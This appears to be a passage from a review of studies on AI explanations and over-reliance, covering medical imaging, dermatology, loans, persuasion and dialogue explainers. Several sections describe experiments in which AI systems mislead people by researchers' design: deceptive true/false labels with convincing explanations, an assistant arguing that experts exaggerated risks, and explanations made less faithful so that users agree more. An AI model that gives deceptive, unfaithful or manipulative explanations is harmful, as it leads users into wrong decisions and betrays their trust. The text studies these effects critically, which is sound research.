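Kayser and colleagues measured the correctness of each explanation separately from the correctness of the suggestion. Three radiologists decided whether the suggested finding was present, then rated from 1 to 7 how much of the explanation was factually right. When the suggestion was wrong, they rated how well the explanation pointed to signs that would be relevant to the suggested finding. A wrong suggestion could therefore have a good explanation, such as one that correctly describes a cloudy patch that would fit pneumonia in a patient who does not have it. The radiologists compared the explanations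 with the X-ray, so their ratings do not measure faithfulness to the classifier.

Splitting the ratings into a better and a worse half gives four combinations, which Kayser and colleagues named.

| Suggestion | Explanation | Name | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | Convincing | People were most certain of their answers |
| Right | Poor | Confusing | Accuracy with text was 6.6 percentage points higher than with heatmaps and 5.7 higher than with both |
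| Wrong | Good | Misleading | With text, people were 10.1 points more likely to accept the wrong suggestion than with no explanation |
| Wrong | Poor | Revealing | People caught more errors than with good explanations, but text showed less of this effect than heatmaps |

Text did well in the confusing cases and badly in the misleading ones because it made people agree with the AI more often. They accepted 67.3% of suggestions that came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types. They were also less sensitive to the quality of written explanations, and a poor text often failed to alert them to a mistake in the way a poor heatmap could.

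Across all the wrong suggestions, accuracy with text alone was 7.3 points lower than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points lower than with a heatmap alone. Adding a heatmap to the text reduced over-reliance, perhaps by showing when the classifier had focused on the wrong part of the X-ray. The improvement can't be because people had less text to read or spent longer on each case, since they took 43.1 seconds with both and 42.8 with text alone.

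When the explanation and the advice matched in quality, as in the convincing and revealing cases, people were most accurate with both text and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 7.1 points higher than with text alone, 6.3 higher than with no explanation and 4.5 higher than with a heatmap alone. When the quality did not match, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

Participants' opinions of the systems matched these results poorly. On average, they ranked the system with text first and the one with heatmaps last, below the one without explanations. They also estimated that the heatmap system was 17% less accurate than the text system, although the two gave equally accurate advice.

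The evidence for over-reliance is not very strong. Over all 80 X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, because the gains and losses from text cancelled out. Some smaller effects lost significance after a correction for the number of tests, though the benefit of combining text and heatmaps in the matching cases remained significant. The clearest difference between text and no explanation appeared only in the misleading cases. The study therefore gives stronger support for adding a heatmap to text than for removing the text.

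### Good evidence for wrong advice

The misleading cases cast doubt on the idea that better explanations will protect users. A study published in *Radiology* in August 2026 found a similar pattern in chest imaging, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. When a language model gave better reasons, readers rejected fewer of its correct suggestions but accepted more of its wrong ones.

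Letting people check the sources does not necessarily solve this. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with citations from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each citation supported the model's answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

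Chanda and colleagues also calculated RAIR and RSR, pooling all the physicians' decisions.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI's answer | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR (switches from wrong to right) | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| RSR (right answers kept against wrong advice) | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when its citations did not seem to support it. When a citation seemed to support it, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small. The physicians also judged the citations after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have judged its citations more generously. No group saw the answers without citations, so the experiment cannot show whether the citations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

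### Laypeople and doctors judging skin images

People without medical training have less knowledge to check an explanation against. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 of them to judge whether the spot in each of 12 photos was a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI system classified ten of the 12 correctly. One group saw only the system's prediction and confidence. The others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows the change in people's accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points.

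| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. That harm was significantly greater than with no explanation (p = 0.035), but the types of explanation did not differ significantly in overall effect.

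The higher average accuracy with text does not show that it taught anyone to judge a mole, because people may only have agreed with the AI more often. Compared with the prediction alone, text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, text would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Average accuracy also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm.

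GPT-4V wrote reasons for whatever the classifier had predicted. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out that its two halves did not match, which is a real warning sign of melanoma. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from the university where several of the researchers work, non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

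Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, in which the physicians had to name the skin disease themselves. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy with any type of explanation, and the researchers conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors. However, only 11.5% of the physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right without the AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much, even if they followed it and replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise helps, because the students worked on the same task and relied on the AI more.

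Unlike the loan study, the experiment compared people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction with people who saw it from the start. Among laypeople, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 8.4 percentage points higher in the group that saw the prediction from the start. This difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors, and the order made no difference to final accuracy. Answering first may therefore reduce over-reliance a little.

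### Explanations of true and false headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, compared explanations with bare labels. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's label for the statement, "true" or "false", and could revise their rating. About half of the participants judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. Within each group, some saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model.

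About half of the verdicts were deceptive, meaning the AI called a true statement false or a false one true. Participants learned this only at the end. One false headline was about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive healthcare. In its deceptive explanation, the AI called the headline true and said the organisation was planning a national bus tour.

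Such explanations describe the world rather than how a model produced its output, so in Walton's terms they are arguments. The experiment therefore tests persuasion directly, but it cannot show whether text helps people understand a model.

A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Deceptive labels also lowered belief in true headlines, and explanations lowered it further. The reported coefficients for these decreases are −1.72 and −0.72, but they come from a regression with interaction terms and may not translate directly into points on the scale.

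Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though they had not preregistered this comparison. The honest explanations may have had less effect simply because people were already closer to the right answer. For example, someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one.

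Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. The explanation about the bus tour fails this test, because the tour could be real even if nobody had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". Among people who saw explanations, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid (p = 0.02). For true headlines, the effect of invalid logic was similar in size but not statistically significant.

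People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly more resistant to deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. This is consistent with the evidence that medical expertise helps, because people can think they know a subject without knowing it.

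### Convincing a reader and changing a decision

The main experiment measured changes in belief, but many studies of written explanations measure only whether people find them convincing. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into short stories explaining a model's predictions. In a survey, 66 laypeople called the stories convincing 93.2% of the time. The 36 data scientists surveyed, who also saw the SHAP charts, did so 77.8% of the time.

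The stories did not have to be accurate to be convincing. One published story about a loan refusal says that the applicant lives in his own house, although the table above it lists him as renting. In a separate survey, GPT-4 explained why a classifier had mislabelled photos, and 75.4% of responses rated its stories at least as convincing as the respondents' own. The figure was still 66.8% when GPT-4 was not told which part of the photo had affected the classification, so it could evidently produce plausible reasons with little information about the classifier.

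Martens and colleagues asked 68 people to answer questions about loan predictions, using a story for half of them and a SHAP chart for the rest.

| Question | Story | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reasons for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two features probably affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
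| Would you make the same loan decision as the model? | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first three rows show the share of correct answers. People did significantly better with stories on the first two questions, but the first question favoured the stories because Martens and colleagues had told GPT-4 to end each one with a summary, which readers only had to recognise among the options. Each question also concerned a different applicant, and questions about some applicants may have been easier than others.

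The last row shows how often people's decisions matched the model's. People agreed with the model no more often when they read stories that almost everyone found convincing than when they saw charts that many misunderstood. With 68 people, the survey could have missed a moderate difference, and it had no group without an explanation. Its results still show why a high rating for convincingness is poor evidence that an explanation will change what people do.

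In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. An AI's suggested doses strongly influenced their prescriptions, but adding a simple explanation of which features mattered did not increase that influence. Doctors who said they found the explanations more useful were no more likely to be influenced by them.

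In a trial on ordering blood products before operations, by contrast, clinicians' ratings and their acceptance of advice were highest for the same explanation. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians made decisions before and after seeing a system's advice, which gave the result alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. They accepted the advice most when it included the interpretation. They also agreed most strongly in that condition that they would like to use the system often, at 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.63 with only SHAP values added and 2.97 with the result alone.

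Clinicians saw the interpretation alongside the SHAP values, so the trial shows the effect of more explanation, not of words compared with pictures. The interpretation also gave them medical content that SHAP values lack. Greater acceptance does not by itself show that the clinicians made better decisions.

### Length, tone and content

Written explanations can make people more likely to accept advice, including wrong advice. The evidence for this is fairly good for laypeople and weaker for clinicians. It is less clear whether the words themselves cause the effect, because the texts in these experiments also differed in length, tone and content from the pictures and from the predictions given without an explanation.

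Length alone does not seem to make an explanation persuasive. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with advice from GPT-4 in one of three written formats or no advice. The short format gave a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The step-by-step format explained how the evidence led to one diagnosis, and the list format compared five possible diagnoses.

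| | Short | Step by step | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 63 | 189 | 209 |
| GPT-4's accuracy (its first choice, for the list) | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice, in points | +5.0 | +12.2 | +2.5 |
| Wrong diagnoses followed, when the explanation was also wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

Radiologists who read the list, one of the two long formats, often followed its first choice when that choice was wrong. Those who read the other, step-by-step reasoning, followed wrong advice no more often than those who read the short format. So detailed reasoning does not necessarily increase over-reliance among specialists.

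The benefit of the step-by-step format over the short one is less certain. It was 7.2 points before adjustment (p = 0.040), but the step-by-step advice was also correct more often. Adjusting for the length of the advice, the time radiologists took and the length of their answers reduced the difference to about 2.5 points.

Tone is harder to rule out. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made it sound more confident, which could explain some of its effect on laypeople. This objection applies less to Kayser and colleagues' system, because it learned from real radiology reports and expressed doubt roughly as radiologists do. People still agreed with its text more often than with the other types of explanation. However, neither experiment varied the tone while keeping the reasons the same.

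The difference in content is the most serious problem. A heatmap shows where a classifier found something important, but a sentence can also name the finding and explain why it suggests a disease. Stories based on SHAP values often add more than this. According to *How good is my story?* (2024), language models include context and assumptions that nobody can check against the SHAP values. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) prompts the language model to identify the causes and effects behind a prediction, although SHAP values do not show them.

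A fairer test would give both groups the same information. One group could see a heatmap highlighting the lower left lung, while the other read only that the classifier had relied mostly on that area. A third group could read a full medical argument for the diagnosis. If only the third group accepted more wrong advice, the cause would be the argument rather than the use of words.

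## Designs made for one domain or one user

A dialogue explainer can be built for one dataset or profession, as Glass-Box was for a German loan dataset. It can also tailor each answer to the user, for example by leaving out changes the user has said are impossible. A system can do either without the other. The main questions about a system built for one dataset are how much work it takes to move it to another and whether it still helps people there. Tailored answers raise a different concern, which is that they may be more convincing without being more informative.

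### What a new dataset requires

Sokol and Flach annotated the loan data by hand so that Glass-Box could describe it in natural sentences. They also marked which features and combinations of features the system should treat as protected, because its answer to "Is the decision fair?" depended on that list. They warn that every new dataset needs its own annotations and possibly a newly trained language component. They recommend a Wizard-of-Oz study instead, unless researchers are committed to deploying such a system. Entering a case by answering spoken questions about 13 features was so laborious that Sokol and Flach switched to ten ready-made applicants.

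Annotations made for lending can be wrong in other domains. Age and gender are typical protected features in lending, but the heart-disease model in the Explainability Assistant uses both as inputs, and doctors have good reason to consider them. With the lending annotations, the system would label many sensible diagnoses unfair.

TalkToModel generates its parser's training questions from existing templates, so the person setting it up needs to supply only the data and the model. But Slack and colleagues note that people use different words when they discuss loans and diseases, and the templates cannot cover all of them. Their best parser was noticeably more accurate on questions about diabetes than on questions about German credit. Anyone moving the system to a third subject would need new test questions to measure how well it worked there.

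Function calling removes the need to train a parser, so most of the remaining work in building a system like the Explainability Assistant requires knowledge of the subject. For example, somebody had to tell the system that the "ca" column in the heart data means the number of major blood vessels visible under fluoroscopy, a type of X-ray. Somebody also has to decide which features a counterfactual may change. The assistant keeps its suggestions within the ranges found in the training data, but a range alone would not stop it from changing a patient's age from 60 to 50.

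An adapted system also has to be tested again from the start. When Barbu and colleagues tested the heart-disease version, they found errors that would be unlikely in an office building, such as the mishandled questions about referring a patient. Adapting such a system can be quick, but checking whether the result is safe to use takes much longer.

### The same assistant in an office building and in healthcare

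Krjutškov and colleagues asked three energy specialists, each with 10 to 20 years of experience, to answer questions about forecasts of a building's electricity use. The specialists answered five questions with explainerdashboard, the dashboard from the TalkToModel evaluation, and then five similar ones with the Explainability Assistant. They got 14 of 15 answers right with the dashboard and all 15 with the assistant. All three gave the assistant the highest rating for willingness to use it again.

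The difference in accuracy amounts to one answer, and everyone had practised on the dashboard before trying the assistant. Krjutškov and colleagues interpret the specialists' more moderate trust ratings as a sign of appropriate caution. But participants only had to look up information, so none of them had to decide whether to follow a forecast.

Barbu and colleagues repeated the comparison for heart disease and varied the order of the two tools. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but kept only five, because the other questionnaires suggested that people had used AI to write their answers or had taken part only for the €25 gift card. These five included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student and students of public health and physiotherapy. Both tools explained the same decision tree with the same methods. The table shows how many people gave a correct or substantive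 answer to four of the questions.

| Question | Assistant | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model predict for this patient? | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| What would happen if one feature changed? | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Which feature contributed most to this patient's prediction? | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Describe the model (assistant) or the dataset (dashboard) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

When using the dashboard, all five people named thalassemia, a blood disorder, as the feature that contributed most. It was the most important feature for the model in general, but the question was about one patient. The dashboard showed the rankings for the model and for the patient next to each other, and two people wrote that they were unsure which one to use. The assistant's answer covered only the patient in the question.

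On a five-point scale, the typical participant rated the assistant two points higher than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding. Median ratings for trust and willingness to use the tool again were the same for both. The participant with the most clinical experience gave the two tools equal ratings throughout.

One person, asked to describe the predictive model, answered "gemini 3.1 flash lite", which was the language model that conducted the conversation. The predictive model was a decision tree, which was right about 80% of the patients it was tested on. Someone who confuses the two may judge the diagnosis by what they have heard about Gemini or by how well the assistant writes, neither of which has anything to do with the tree. A dialogue explainer could reduce the confusion by naming the explained model and its accuracy whenever it gives a prediction.

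Another participant, who worked in primary care in Estonia, pointed out that family doctors there do not have the fluoroscopy result. Barbu and colleagues had removed the few patients with missing values before training the tree, but for these doctors the value would be missing for every patient. This is a more serious obstacle than an unclear label, because the doctors would need a different model rather than a better explanation of this one. The participant also noted that Estonian doctors measure cholesterol in millimoles per litre, while both tools showed milligrams per decilitre. A reading of 240 on the screen is about 6.2 in their units.

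All three people who gave follow-up interviews wanted the two tools combined. One suggested putting the chat inside the dashboard, another putting parts of the dashboard into the chat, and the third was open to either. The third also felt that a dashboard suits a clinic better because it shows the expertise of the person using it. This could affect whether professionals adopt a tool, however good its explanations are.

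A study of five people can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. If one of the five users mistakes the language model for the classifier, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The contrast between four right answers and none is also weaker evidence than it looks. Four people did better with the assistant and nobody did better with the dashboard, but if the tools were equally good, a split this one-sided in either direction would happen by chance about one time in eight. The assistant question was also always about the same patient, and the dashboard question was always about a different one, so the patients may account for some of the difference.

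There is better evidence that users confuse the most important features for one patient with those for all patients. The much larger TalkToModel evaluation used the same dashboard software, and questions about the most important features for one patient also accounted for nearly half of the errors made with it, so a dashboard that separated the two rankings more clearly might avoid the problem. The energy specialists made at most one such error with this dashboard, perhaps because their model had only three features.

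### Adding knowledge about the subject

SHAP can show that gender mattered most to a prediction about a *Titanic* passenger, but not why it mattered on the ship. *Enhancing Model Transparency* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2024) adds this kind of background to a dialogue explainer, stored as trees of arguments. Each tree starts with a claim about one feature, for example, that women were more likely to survive than men, and continues with arguments for and against it. One supporting argument is that women had priority for the lifeboats.

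Feustel and colleagues' dialogue software was fairly portable. They trained the part that interprets questions with placeholders instead of feature names and values, so it did not depend on a particular dataset. However, they had to prepare the background knowledge separately for each dataset. They took the *Titanic* arguments from published research and had ChatGPT write the credit arguments, which they then checked. They linked every argument to the right feature by hand.

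Feustel and colleagues tested the system on 32 people, each of whom had one conversation about the *Titanic* and one about credit. Background knowledge was available in only one of the two conversations. Half of the participants discussed models trained on correct labels, and the other half discussed models trained on reversed labels, so that good applicants counted as bad and survivors as dead. The researchers expected the background knowledge to help people notice the reversed models. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

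| Statement | Model | Background not requested | Background requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| I agree with the system's decisions | Sound | 3.69 | 3.89 |
| I agree with the system's decisions | Reversed | 2.48 | 2.60 |
| The decisions are plausible | Sound | 3.65 | 4.00 |
| The decisions are plausible | Reversed | 2.44 | 3.40 |

These ratings do not support the abstract's claim that users tended to evaluate the models more effectively when they had background knowledge. People who did not request it rated the sound models 1.21 points more plausible than the reversed ones, compared with only 0.60 points among those who did. The gap in agreement with the decisions was nearly the same in both groups. None of the differences between the groups was significant, and only five of the conversations about reversed models included the background knowledge. Feustel and colleagues suspect that people were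 rating the whole system and not just its predictions.

People also requested the extra information in only 14 of the 32 conversations where it was available. Those who did may already have been more curious or more favourable to the system, so the ratings do not isolate the information's effect.

A published sample conversation shows another risk. The explainer says that the loan's size was the most influential reason for predicting approval. When the user asks why a high amount would improve his chances, the explainer replies that larger loans may be riskier for lenders. This is generally true, but it is a reason to refuse a large loan, so it doesn't explain why the model counted the size in favor of approval. A user who doesn't read the reply closely could easily take it as an answer.

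Background knowledge may work better when everyone receives it. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) describes an investment experiment by Dikmen and Burns with an assistant that was sometimes wrong. Non-experts who were also told why each factor mattered trusted the assistant less and made fewer risky investments, sometimes against its advice. That knowledge gave them an independent basis for judging the advice, which loan officers using SHAP charts lacked.

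### Fitting the explanation to the person

A system can tailor an explanation by choosing which true facts to report, by changing how it presents them, or by changing the facts themselves. For example, an applicant who cannot stay another year in her job can get a different counterfactual that is still true of the model. Sokol and Flach argue that choosing facts to suit the user matters more than customising the interface, which may only give an impression of personalisation.

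Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested changes in presentation. They told 407 people in the UK about Harborview, a fictional city planning automatic flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterward, they decided and rated their confidence again.

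The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone. It explained these arguments to one group with analogies from each person's job, studies or hobbies. It gave a second group praise, friendly greetings and emojis. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

The plain version was the most persuasive. Confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less when the assistant only tailored its arguments or was only warm. When it did both, confidence fell about as much as with the plain version. The analogies may have diluted the arguments, since they added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the budget. The irrelevant facts in the experiment on predicting a student's grades had a similar effect.

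The evidence for these differences is fairly weak. The estimated effects of tailoring and warmth were too small for the experiment to detect reliably, and neither was significant after Yazan and colleagues adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. The results support the claim that an assistant can persuade people without tailoring more strongly than the claim that tailoring makes it less persuasive.

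Neither tailoring nor warmth detectably changed what people decided. Between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, while 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approval. The study had no group without an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds anyway, but the imbalance suggests that the assistant had a considerable effect.

The experiment cannot show whether tailoring helps people understand a model or makes them follow wrong advice, because the assistant was not explaining a model's prediction and the budget question had no right answer. Participants were also unfamiliar with the subject and had no stake in the outcome. In a study of film recommendations, *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025), tailored explanations scored 5.38 for how well they met people's need to understand, compared with 4.97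 for generic explanations and 4.94 for none. People may well enjoy hearing why a film suits them more than having flood barriers explained in terms of their hobby.

Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tailored explanations of an AI's predictions to each user by making them less faithful. They had 167 people make decisions without AI and worked out which criteria each person seemed to use. The participants then saw the AI's predictions with explanations that mixed the AI's real criteria with their own, in proportions ranging from only the AI's to only the participant's. The predictions never changed, and participants did not know the explanations had been adjusted.

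When the explanations leaned heavily towards users' own criteria, users agreed with the AI more often about whether someone had a high income and whether two people would want another date. In the dating task, even a small adjustment had an effect. This is a particularly direct example of the danger of plausible but unfaithful explanations, because the plausible reasons were the users' own.

In a third task, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, agreement did not change significantly, but trust and satisfaction still rose. Once participants learned what the researchers had done, 71.8% objected to it for a decision this serious, and 95.2% said a system should disclose it.

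### Familiar subjects and unfamiliar ones

Tailored explanations affected agreement in the income and dating domains but not in criminal justice, whereas they affected trust ratings in all three. From a questionnaire alone, it would have seemed that they also influenced people's decisions about reoffending. No real defendant's future depended on the answers, and most of the medical experiments described earlier had no real stakes either, so it is hard to predict from any of these studies how people would behave when a mistake could harm someone.

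Familiarity with the subject changes what people learn and whether they notice errors. Ford and Keane asked 96 English speakers to judge whether an image classifier had recognised handwritten numerals correctly. Each classification came with three similar examples from the training data as an explanation. The participants judged both ordinary numerals and numerals in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. They took longer with Kannada and found it harder to recognise both right and wrong classifications. They had seen a standard version of every numeral, but they did not know how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one, and the examples did not make up for this.

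Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared an app that judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving with one that judged whether chemicals were safe. In the first of four experiments, 177 people studied 16 decisions with explanations, then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. They found the alcohol app's explanations more helpful and predicted its decisions more accurately. They may already have known much of what was in the explanations, since most people know that alcohol has a stronger effect on an empty stomach. When Celar and Byrne used apps that gave wrong decisions and explanations, people did worse with the alcohol app than with the chemical app. Their knowledge of alcohol probably made it harder to learn how a faulty app behaved.

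These results make it risky to apply findings from the income experiments, which used familiar features, to medicine. The unsuccessful diabetes pilot by Mindlin and colleagues had already suggested this. A doctor would know the medical terms but might also assume that the model reasons as a doctor does.

People can like an explanation without learning more from it, a pattern that has appeared with both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. In Celar and Byrne's first experiment, people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones with the same content, but predicted the app no better after reading them. *Features of Explainability* (2022) likewise reports greater satisfaction and trust with counterfactuals, and only slightly better accuracy. This pattern seems safer to generalise than any ranking of formats. But Celar and Byrne also found that counterfactuals improved people's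 own decisions about alcohol and chemicals, so the advantage can depend on whether people are predicting the system or solving the problem themselves.

### From a loan to a diagnosis

A lender's model helps determine the outcome being explained. If the applicant's score reaches 2.0, she gets the loan, so a counterfactual can show her how to get one. Whether a patient has heart disease doesn't depend on the model's prediction. Suppose the explainer reports that the model would have predicted no disease if the patient's blood pressure had been lower. Medication might lower his blood pressure and change the prediction without changing his arteries. This explanation has the same form as the loan advice, but it only describes the model.

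The person asking is usually different too. The applicant wants to change the decision, while the doctor wants to know whether to believe the prediction. She needs evidence about the patient that she can compare with her own examination, and a list of changes that would flip the prediction contains little of it. She may also be in a hurry, and people in the smart-home study tended to prefer plain causal explanations to counterfactuals when they were short of time.

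Even moving a system from one clinic to another can make it much less useful. The heart-disease data come from patients examined at a specialist centre in Cleveland, 46% of whom had the disease. In testing, the tree identified 75% of the people with the disease and correctly cleared 84% of those without it. Suppose a family doctor used it on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 had the disease, and these rates stayed the same. It would find about 38 of the 50 and raise 152 false alarms, so only one in five of its warnings would be right, compared with about four in five in the Cleveland test. The explainer could describe the tree's reasons for every false alarm accurately and fluently, but the doctor could not tell from those reasons that most of the tree's warnings were now wrong.
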